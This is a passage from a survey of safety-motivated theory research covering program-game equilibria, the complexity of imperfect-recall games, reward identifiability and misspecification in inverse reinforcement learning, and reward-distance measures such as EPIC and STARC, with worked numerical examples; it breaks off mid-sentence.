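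*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, examines how hard such plans are to compute. The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in *p*, and expected payoffs in other games of this kind are also polynomials, often in many variables. Finding the best plan means maximizing this polynomial, which is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard even if chance moves first, the player then makes just two choices with at most three options each, and no decision recurs.

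The two combinations of belief and decision theory define weaker goals, in which the player needs only a plan that they would not want to change once the game is under way. Finding such a plan is still NP-hard in the evidential version. In the causal version, it means finding a point where no small change in the plan gives a first-order gain. This is complete for the class CLS, which contains problems that one can solve by repeatedly making small improvements, though possibly very slowly. Researchers know no fast general method for these problems but do not expect them to be NP-hard.

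Forgetful players who randomise separately at each decision may have no Nash equilibrium, as in the game with the hidden shoes. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), also by Tewolde and colleagues, shows that even an approximate version of deciding whether one exists is complete for a class believed to be harder than NP. The causal version always has an equilibrium, and approximating it is in the class PPAD, as is finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games.

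These two papers have the least direct connection to safety in this section. They follow from Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier question about when self-locating beliefs lead a player to choose what she would have planned in advance. The case for calling the complexity results safety-motivated therefore depends on that wider research programme.

### Who used the results

Game theorists and economists had taken up program equilibrium before safety researchers did. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an economics paper on conditional promises, discusses Tennenholtz's program equilibrium alongside shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. In *Program equilibrium*, published in the *International Journal of Game Theory*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) looked for a less fragile version by seeking combinations of moves consistent with each program's conditions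 on the others. Barasz and colleagues objected that there may be several such combinations or none, so this approach does not give a program that can always choose a move.

The safety researchers thus offered new solutions to an existing problem. *Theory and Decision*, an established decision theory journal, published Oesterheld's simulation result thirty years after Howard's early paper on the subject. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's theorem as a contribution to logic, which is weaker evidence of its value to game theorists.

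Several later papers build on these results, but most come from the same circle of researchers and are joint work with specialists rather than outside use. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, both at Carnegie Mellon University's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, wrote the 2025 paper on choosing games and contributed to the work on simulation and imperfect recall. Conitzer was already an established specialist who had published with Tuomas Sandholm in 2005 on the complexity of eliminating bad strategies. Paul Goldberg, an Oxford expert on the complexity of equilibria, co-wrote the 2023 paper on forgetful players.

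Two more papers come from another safety group, the Center on Long-Term Risk. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's simulating programs to players with private information and draws on earlier economic work on commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) lets programs renegotiate. If their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace it with one that is better for both sides. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) cites the 2024 paper and three others on the subject, as well as research on auctions.

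The best candidate for outside use is *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning. Its appendix uses Löb's theorem to show that FairBot cooperates, and analyses whether a player could gain by deviating. The appendix does more than cite a known result in passing, but it restates that result without deriving a new one from it.

Oesterheld told Filan that program games are understudied because most game theorists find the setting strange, since people can't read each other's source code. Trading firms use programs against each other, but they have good reasons to keep the code secret. His remarks are a participant's impression of the field. A limited search up to October 2026 did not cover economics journals, so it cannot show whether economists have used the robust programs or safe Pareto improvements.

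## Which rewards can be identified from behaviour

An observer usually has to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, though a program that can read another program's code may find the goal written there. The park visitor in the background section moved from a sunny bench to a shady one, and any reward that assigns a higher value to shade explains the move. Her reward is partially identifiable, because even unlimited observation would leave several rewards possible. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, but others lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change.

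### Early results

In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether watching a controller act optimally could reveal the cost function it minimises. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its first formal treatment in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted models of how humans and animals learn, and a way to give artificial agents suitable rewards.

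Ng and Russell described every reward that fits an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. A constant reward always fits, because it makes every action optimal. They chose among the others by taking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one reward, but the agent's actual reward may be different.

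A year earlier, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had found a large family of changes to a reward that never affect which policies are optimal. They were studying how to speed up learning by giving an agent extra rewards as hints. Their method, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for going from state *s* to state *s*′.

Suppose Φ is 10 for the shady bench and 0 for the sunny one, with γ = 0.9. The visitor gets an extra 9 for moving into the shade, loses 1 for every minute she stays there and loses 10 if she goes back. If she moves into the shade and stays, the discounted later losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. Whatever she does, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the bench where she started, so her best plan stays the same in any environment.

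### The ambiguity for an agent that randomises

If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals nothing about how much better that action is than the others. Its behaviour reveals more if it sometimes makes mistakes, and makes serious ones less often than minor ones. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly what this kind of behaviour reveals.

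Their agent is entropy-regularised, which means that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. A number λ sets the size of the bonus. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and let *v*(*s*) be the most the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, including bonuses. The total value of an action is *f*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*v*(*s*′)], where E is the average over possible next states. The agent's best policy π takes each action with probability

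π(*a*|*s*) = exp( (*f*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*v*(*s*′)] − *v*(*s*)) / λ ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)].

An observer with enough data knows the policy and the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows λ and γ, which leaves only *v* unknown. They prove that every choice of the function *v* gives exactly one reward, and that an agent with that reward would behave as observed.

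The proof has to show that an agent with this reward would have the value function *v*. Suppose its value function were *v* + λ*g*. The equations for the agent's value imply that exp *g*(*s*) is an average of terms of the form exp(γ × an average of *g*). At the state where *g* is largest, this gives max *g* ≤ γ max *g*, so max *g* cannot be positive, because γ is less than 1. The same argument at the state where *g* is smallest shows that *g* is never negative, so *g* is 0 everywhere and the value function is *v*.

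We can also see the ambiguity by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. The *n* missing numbers are the values of *v*.

Suppose the park visitor ends each minute in the shade with probability 0.8, whichever bench she began it on. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If we set *v* to 0 everywhere, the rewards are just the logarithms of the probabilities, log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. If we keep *v* at 0 for the sun but set it to 1.54 for the shade, the formula gives −1.61 for both actions in the sun and −0.07 for both in the shade. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so we can add 1.61 throughout to make the numbers easier to compare:

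| Bench and action | Reward if *v* is 0 everywhere | Reward if *v* is 1.54 higher in the shade |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Sun, move to the shade | 1.39 | 0 |
| Shade, stay | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| Shade, move to the sun | 0 | 1.54 |

In the middle column she gets a reward for ending a minute in the shade, and in the right-hand column she gets it for starting a minute there. Both rewards produce the same 80% preference for the shade.

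The term *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −*v*, averaged over next states. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity in the reward for an entropy-regularised agent in a known environment. A strictly optimal agent's behaviour leaves further ambiguity. For example, if a visitor always chose the shade, those choices would be consistent with any positive number in place of 1.39.

### The economists' version

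Economists had reached essentially the same result through dynamic discrete choice, which models people who repeatedly choose among a few options. In one example, a manager decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. The manager has private reasons for or against each option, which the economist treats as random. Under a standard assumption about their distribution, the manager's choice probabilities have the same form as those of an entropy-regularised agent.

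In 1994 John Rust discussed what one can identify in such models, and Magnac and Thesmar returned to the question in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar jointly with Cao and colleagues for the theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to shaping. The economists Magnac and Thesmar published their work 19 years before Cao and colleagues.

We can always single out a reward by adding a convention, such as fixing the reward of one option at 0 in every state. If we set the reward for staying put to 0 on both benches in the park, the formula gives 13.86 for moving into the shade and −13.86 for moving out of it. These rewards also predict the 80% exactly. But they describe a visitor who gets nothing from sitting in the shade and a great deal from walking there, and that description results from our choice of which option to fix.

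### A second discount factor or environment

Cao and colleagues had a reason from economics for wanting the true reward. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policies, so a forecaster can't simply extrapolate from past behaviour. To predict what people will do under a new policy, an economist needs to know what they are trying to achieve.

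Changing the discount factor can distinguish rewards that previously predicted the same behaviour. Suppose another visitor has the same tastes but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. If she gets 1.39 for each minute that ends in the shade, she still chooses the shade 80% of the time, because the reward is immediate. If she gets 1.54 for each minute that begins there, the reward comes a minute later and she chooses the shade only 68% of the time. If staying put is worth 0, moving into the shade 13.86 and moving out of it −13.86, she chooses the shade 99.9% of the time. Each reward compatible with the first visitor's behaviour predicts a different percentage for the second, so observing both visitors determines the reward up to a constant.

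The general theorem covers two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. A change to the reward escapes notice in both cases only if it is a shaping in both. This requires functions *w* and *w̃* with

*w*(*s*) − γE[*w*(*s*′)] = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃Ẽ[*w̃*(*s*′)]

for every state and action, where the marks on the right indicate the second agent's discount factor and environment. If this equation forces at least one of the functions to be constant, Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing, and the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. There is one equation for each state and action and only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

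The result is less useful if the two cases are nearly alike. A visitor with γ = 0.89 would choose the shade 80% of the time under one reward in the table and 79.8% under the other. Telling the two rewards apart would take about 100,000 recorded choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

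A second environment also doesn't help identify the reward when actions never affect which state comes next. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that lands in a random state at every step, whatever it does. One state gives 10 more reward than the others, but the agent can't make itself more likely to reach that state, so it behaves just as it would if every state gave the same reward.

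### A fixed end

Kim and colleagues showed that a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a known end. In the last minute before the park closes, the visitor has no later minutes to consider. If she gets a reward for ending a minute in the shade, she still chooses the shaded bench 80% of the time. If the reward is for beginning a minute there, her last move doesn't affect her reward, so she chooses each bench half the time. Her behaviour near closing time therefore distinguishes the two rewards, just as observing her under a second discount factor would.

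Their theorems concern environments where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. In these environments, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 and no discounting follows each possible path from a given starting point with a probability proportional to exp(total reward of the path). If it takes one path three times as often as another, the first path's total reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Kim and colleagues call a model weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of every path, up to a constant for each starting point. They call it strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every step, up to one constant.

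Recovering the reward for each step from the totals for whole paths means solving a system of linear equations, which has a unique solution only if the paths are varied enough. Suppose a commuter moves between home and office at every step. Raising every reward at home by 1 and lowering every reward at the office by 1/γ adds the same amount to all paths of a given length, so we can't detect the change from her behaviour. If she can sometimes stay at home for an extra step, the change no longer adds the same amount to all those paths. The test therefore depends on whether there is some number of steps after which the agent could be anywhere.

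Cao and colleagues released their first preprint before Kim and colleagues' paper came out, and then extended that paper's result to environments with random outcomes. The two groups were working on nearly the same problem in 2021, and both were thinking of economic models. Kim and colleagues mention investors, farmers and doctors, and a bank that wants to predict how its customers would respond to a change in the economy.

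### What each kind of data leaves undetected

Like demonstrations, people's preferences between two pieces of behaviour give information about a reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put these sources into one framework and asked which ambiguities about the reward matter for which purpose.

One can treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. Two rewards are indistinguishable if the function returns the same output for both. An application, such as computing an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward. The data source is good enough for the application if any two indistinguishable rewards give the same result in the application. This lets a researcher check whether an ambiguity in the reward is harmless without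 having to remove it.

Rewards in this framework may depend on an action, the state it is taken in and the state it leads to. This allows a further kind of ambiguity. Suppose a fairground stall offers a customer either a sure prize worth 1 or a ticket that wins half the time. A winning ticket is worth 3 to her and a losing one 0. She would make the same choices if they were worth 2 and 1, because the average would still be 1.5. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S*′-redistribution.

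The main results are as follows, leaving out rewards for events that can't occur:

| What the observer sees | Changes that stay hidden | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The policy of an entropy-regularised agent | Potential shaping and *S*′-redistribution | Yes |
| The exact total reward of each complete path | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state | Yes |
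| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | None | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Rescaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of rewards | Not always |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. In the standard model of noise, a person prefers one fragment to another with a probability that depends on the difference in total reward. If she prefers a single step to nothing 73% of the time, the reward for that step is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If she never erred, her choices would reveal only that the reward is positive.

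At the fairground, the observer learns from error-free comparisons that winning is better than the sure prize, which is better than losing. Values of 3, 1 and 0 fit this order, and so do 1.5, 1 and 0. The ticket is worth 1.5 on average with the first set of values, so the customer should take it, but only 0.75 with the second, so she should take the sure prize. However, noisy comparisons have an advantage only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, and real people may err in other ways.

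An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Suppose the stall owner reduces the chance of winning to 10%. If winning is worth 3 and losing 0, the ticket is now worth 0.3, less than the sure prize. If the observer had inferred values of 2 and 1 instead, the ticket would seem worth 1.1, and a machine acting for the customer would wrongly choose the ticket.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go arbitrarily wrong. For any expected values one chooses for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward fits all the old data and produces those values. The result applies to anything computed from the expected values of actions, including all the policies in the table.

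Cao and colleagues can identify a reward well enough to predict behaviour elsewhere, which is compatible with this result because they let the reward depend only on the state and the action. This adds no restriction while the environment is fixed, because a reward that depends on the outcome can be replaced by its average over the outcomes. That average changes when the odds change, but their method would assume that the ticket still has a reward of 1.5 when it wins only 10% of the time.

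The same difference explains why a second environment removes shaping in their theorem. If rewards may depend on the next state, a shaped reward produces the same behaviour as the original in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing behaviour in more of these environments cannot reveal the shaping. This is harmless for anyone who only wants good behaviour in those environments, but it prevents a psychologist from learning whether the visitor likes sitting in the shade or walking there.

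### Learning a person's reward over many tasks

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separated harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the reward, from those that further observation could remove. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considered a machine that learns what a person wants in one task and then acts for her in others, and measured how many observations it would take to remove the second kind of ambiguity.

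In their model, a person's reward in each task has two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the machine, such as a reward for parking a car. The other is unknown and the same in every task, such as a reward for courtesy to other drivers. A machine that optimised only the known part might park the car well but block in the one next to it.

If the machine can design the tasks, it can find the unknown part of a person's reward by binary search. Suppose each state's unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, and one reference state has a reward of 0. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or go to the reference state. The machine adds a known reward for staying. If she stays when it adds −0.5, the state's unknown reward is at least 0.5, and if she leaves, it is at most 0.5. Each choice halves the range. The machine can test all the states in the same task, so ten demonstrations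 determine every reward to within 0.001, however many states there are.

A machine can't usually choose its tasks. In another version of the model, tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The machine proposes a policy for each, and the person shows it the right behaviour only if its policy falls short by more than ε. The machine keeps a region of possible rewards in the shape of an ellipsoid and acts on the reward at its centre. Every mistake rules out at least half of the region, and the machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With *d* unknown numbers, it makes at most

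2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d* / ε)

mistakes, however long it runs. The machine may never identify the reward, but it then also never meets enough tasks in which its ignorance matters. For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to *d* log(1/ε). A finite number of mistakes is reassuring when each one is cheap. It is much less so for a self-driving car.

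### Preferences and irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows the behavioural model, which connects rewards to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the observer has to learn this model too. They call the model a planner, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy.

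Without further assumptions, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since there is always a planner that connects them. This is not surprising, and the usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They found three absurd explanations that are always among the simplest:

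- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares program lengths. Given any correct planner and reward, a program can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the absurd explanations, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. This assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. One could invent a language that describes the true explanation in a single character, but only someone who already knew that explanation would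 have a reason to choose it.

The argument that simplicity favours the absurd explanations also requires the true explanation to be much longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main argument is that a realistic account of human biases needs a lot of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so observed behaviour alone may not determine the account.

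Another of their results doesn't depend on a conjecture. It reverses the sign of both the true planner and the true reward, so that a person who pursues her goals with ordinary human skill is described as having the opposite goals and being just as good at defeating them. The behaviour is identical and the description is hardly any longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite. Observing her in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed explanation fits those equally well.

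A machine that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm by pursuing goals it had wrongly attributed to people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how few of them a machine needs, which the theorem does not address. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner, and the next section considers what happens when that assumption is wrong.

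### Safety motives

Amin and colleagues say in their introduction that their results are relevant to AI safety, and they cite the safety literature on misspecified rewards. Their acknowledgements list only a general science grant and a university fellowship, so the work was not a project of a dedicated safety organisation. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is more clearly part of AI safety. It begins with the problem of aligning powerful AI systems with human values, and its funders included an AI safety research programme and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

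Skalse and colleagues' paper is less obviously motivated by safety. They present it as help for practitioners choosing a data source, and they hardly mention safety. But Skalse belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and three of the five authors worked on the paper at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Russell, another author, was also based. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say they want to know when one can infer a person's true preferences and intentions. This wider research programme is the main reason to count the 2022 results as safety-motivated.

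Neither Cao and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues give a safety motive. Their papers belong to the field that safety researchers were contributing to, and the papers' success is not evidence that the field accepted work on safety.

### Who used the results

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning, unlike that on causal inference or game theory, is published at the leading machine-learning conferences. The safety-motivated papers appeared there too, which is evidence that the field accepted them. Russell's part in the 2022 paper is further evidence, since he helped found the field, though he also leads research on safety.

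Other theorists cite this work. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland, Viano and colleagues, cites both papers by Amin and his co-authors and the one by Skalse and colleagues. Its subject is close to that of all three papers, since several experts can provide the varied evidence that a single expert can't. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), whose title uses Skalse and colleagues' term for the problem, cites their paper and Skalse's later work on wrong behavioural models.

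The same paper cites a 2023 study by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli of how much data inverse reinforcement learning needs, a question that Skalse and Abate leave aside. It also cites Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work on identifying rewards when the agent faces constraints, and on when a learned reward carries over to a new environment. These researchers work on questions that Skalse and colleagues also asked, but neither that overlap nor the citations establish that their proofs depend on the safety-motivated theorems.

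The evidence that later papers used the results is much clearer for Cao and colleagues. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives their condition on two environments from its own theorem about shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends their description of the ambiguity from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the finite-horizon version of their formula for all compatible rewards and searches among those rewards for one with a simple structure.

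Work that joins inverse reinforcement learning to econometrics also draws on Cao and colleagues. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) cites them on the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and adds a convention that selects one reward. The 2026 lecture note presents their theorem alongside the economists' older one. The 2026 survey of both fields reports a further result from 2022, that learned rewards can transfer to new environments even when they are not fully identified, if the observed environments differ enough.

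There is no comparable sign that econometricians have used the safety-motivated results, although the evidence up to October 2026 does not include a systematic search of economics journals. The visible borrowing was by safety researchers from econometrics. Skalse and colleagues cite Rust and the later literature on identifying dynamic choice models. They also follow the econometrician Charles Manski in describing what the data leave open instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains.

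*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a similar approach to games. It looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as a player's exact reward, rather than for the exact reward itself. Skalse and colleagues proposed this kind of standard, under which a reward is good enough if the remaining errors don't affect its use. But economists and machine-learning researchers had their own reasons to adopt such a standard, so the resemblance alone is not evidence of influence.

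## Inferring rewards with a wrong model of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act optimally or make only simple random mistakes. Orsini and colleagues reported in 2021 that human data differ detectably from data generated under this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal the right behavioural model, so several groups asked how wrong the assumed model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

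### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes a model *f*, but the person really follows *g*. If her reward is *R*\*, the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*) and settles on some reward *R* for which *f*(*R*) is that same policy. Whether *R* is close enough to *R*\* depends on what the observer wants it for, so one first decides which rewards to treat as equivalent. The model *f* is then robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

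1. If *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent.
2. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), then *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that *g* can produce is also one that *f* can produce.
4. *f* and *g* differ for at least one reward.

The first condition guarantees the observer infers a reward equivalent to the true one. The third ensures the observer never sees behaviour the assumed model rules out, and the fourth only requires the model to be wrong.

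The second condition excludes lucky successes. Suppose a host must decide whether to serve each guest tea or coffee. He assumes that guests who love one of the drinks ask for it and that guests with a mild preference keep quiet. In fact, all the guests ask for the drink they prefer. The host overestimates how strongly some of them feel, but he always serves the right drink. Skalse and Abate's definition doesn't count this as robustness, because if his model had been true, he would have had to guess what the quiet guests wanted.

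Two rewards can be equivalent in two senses. They may have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a machine that will act optimally in the same environment. Or they may rank all policies in the same order, which also matters if the machine has to choose between second-best options. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, *S*′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

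A short lemma makes it possible to work out what a model is robust to. If *f* meets the second condition, it is robust to a different model *g* exactly when *g*(*R*) = *f*(*t*(*R*)) for some function *t* that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. This means the real person must behave as the imagined person would with an equivalent reward.

To prove this, suppose first that *f* is robust to *g*. By the third condition, there is a reward *R*′ with *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*), and by the first, *R*′ is equivalent to *R*. We can therefore let *t*(*R*) be *R*′. Conversely, suppose *g* has the required form and *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). Then *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*t*(*R*₂)), so *R*₁ is equivalent to *t*(*R*₂) and therefore to *R*₂.

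### Three standard models

The first standard model is optimality, in which the observer assumes that the person uses every optimal action. Two rewards then produce the same behaviour exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Replacing a reward with an equivalent one therefore never changes the behaviour, so by the lemma the model is not robust to any misspecification. For example, if a park visitor likes the sunny and shady benches equally but always sits in the shade out of habit, the observer would wrongly conclude that she prefers the shade.

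A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The temperature parameter *β* controls how often it makes mistakes. An observer who assumes this model will correctly identify the optimal policies as long as the person gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest probability. But the observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though perhaps with a different temperature from the one assumed.

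Suppose the park has a third bench, which is wet. A minute in the shade is worth 3 to the visitor, one in the sun 2 and one on the wet bench 0. She chooses the shade 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, because when she errs she picks a bench at random. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with *β* = 1 infers that the shade is worth log 8, or about 2.1, more than either other bench. The observer identifies the best bench but wrongly values the other two equally. If the shady bench were taken, this inferred reward would give a machine no reason to choose the sun over the wet bench.

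The third model is the entropy-regularised agent from the previous section, which gets a bonus for being unpredictable. It can prefer a worse action because it leads to more choices. Suppose one door leads to a single prize worth 1 and another leads to ten prizes worth 0.5 each, of which the agent may take one. With a bonus of weight 1 and no discounting, the agent takes the second door 86% of the time, because choosing at random among ten prizes adds log 10, or 2.3, to that door's value. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the prizes behind the second door were better.

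| Model the observer assumes | Real behaviour for which the inferred optimal policies are right | Real behaviour for which the inferred order of policies is right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every best action | No other behaviour | None, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | Boltzmann-rational with another temperature |
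| Entropy-regularised | Some, but with no simple description | Entropy-regularised with another bonus weight |

### Wrong discount factors and wrong odds

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. Reward shaping that doesn't affect behaviour at one discount factor can affect it at another, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a badly wrong reward.

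In the two-bench example, suppose the visitor gets 0.5 for each minute she ends in the sun. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, her behaviour fits both her real reward and a second reward, which also adds 90 for each minute she ends in the shade and subtracts 100 for each minute she begins there. At a discount factor of 0.9 these changes cancel, because a loss of 100 a minute later counts as 90 now. At 0.89 the loss counts as only 89, so each minute in the shade brings a net gain of 1, twice what the sun is worth. A machine that used the second reward with her real discount factor would always send her to the shade. It would rank all policies in exactly the opposite order from hers.

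The machine can't avoid the problem by planning with the assumed discount factor of 0.9. Two visitors whose rewards differ by shaping at 0.89 behave identically, but at 0.9 their rewards can make different benches optimal. The machine would then be wrong about at least one of them.

Wrong probabilities can cause similar errors through *S*′-redistribution. At the fairground stall, a winning ticket is worth 3 to the customer, a losing one 0 and the sure prize 1. Suppose she knows that a ticket wins 49% of the time, but the observer thinks it wins half the time. The ticket is worth 1.47 to her on average, so she buys it. The observer could conclude that winning is worth 303 and losing −300, since these values average 1.5 at even odds, just as 3 and 0 do. At the real odds they average −4.53, so a machine using them to act for her would refuse the ticket.

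Skalse and Abate proved that such errors are possible for any behavioural model in which shaping and *S*′-redistribution leave behaviour unchanged, which includes all three standard models. A wrong discount factor can cause them in every environment except one where actions never affect the next state. Knowing more about the reward can help. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

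These results require the inferred reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but left this case to later work. Studying it required a way to measure how different two rewards are.

### Distances between rewards

The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure for this purpose. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 gives a list far from the original that still ranks policies in the same order. A list of very small rewards and its negative are close together, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

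In *Quantifying differences in reward functions* (2021), Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first removes potential shaping. Let *m*(*s*) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the next state are chosen at random, and let *M* be the average of *m* over all states. Each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is replaced by

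*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γm*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*) − *γM*.

The distance is then √((1 − *ρ*)/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over random transitions. It is 0 when the rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly negatively correlated. The calculation doesn't use the environment's real transition probabilities, so they don't need to be known.

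*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that EPIC does not remove *S*′-redistribution. Consider a machine with a green button, a red button and a lamp. Pressing green while the lamp is off gives a reward of 1 if the lamp stays off and 0.5 if it comes on. All other rewards are zero. A second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Under both functions, a policy is better the more often it presses green while the lamp is off, whatever the odds of the lamp coming on, so they always order policies the same way. Yet their EPIC distance is about 0.36 if the discount factor is 0.9 and all states and actions have equal weight.

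EPIC gives an upper limit on how much a machine can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is proportional to the size of the numbers in the true reward. Those numbers can be huge even when the best and worst policies are only one point apart. A guarantee of losing at most ten points is then worthless, because no policy can lose more than one.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed to fix both faults. To compute one:

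1. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all rewards that differ from it by shaping and *S*′-redistribution.
2. Divide the representative by its length, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The first step can use the value function *V* of any fixed policy as the potential. The standard reward for action *a* in state *s* is then the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*s*′) over the possible next states.

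A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. Write *J*₁(*π*) for the expected total of reward *R*₁ under policy *π*, and suppose a machine optimising *R*₂ moves from *π*₁ to a policy *π*₂ that is at least as good under *R*₂. Its loss under *R*₁ satisfies

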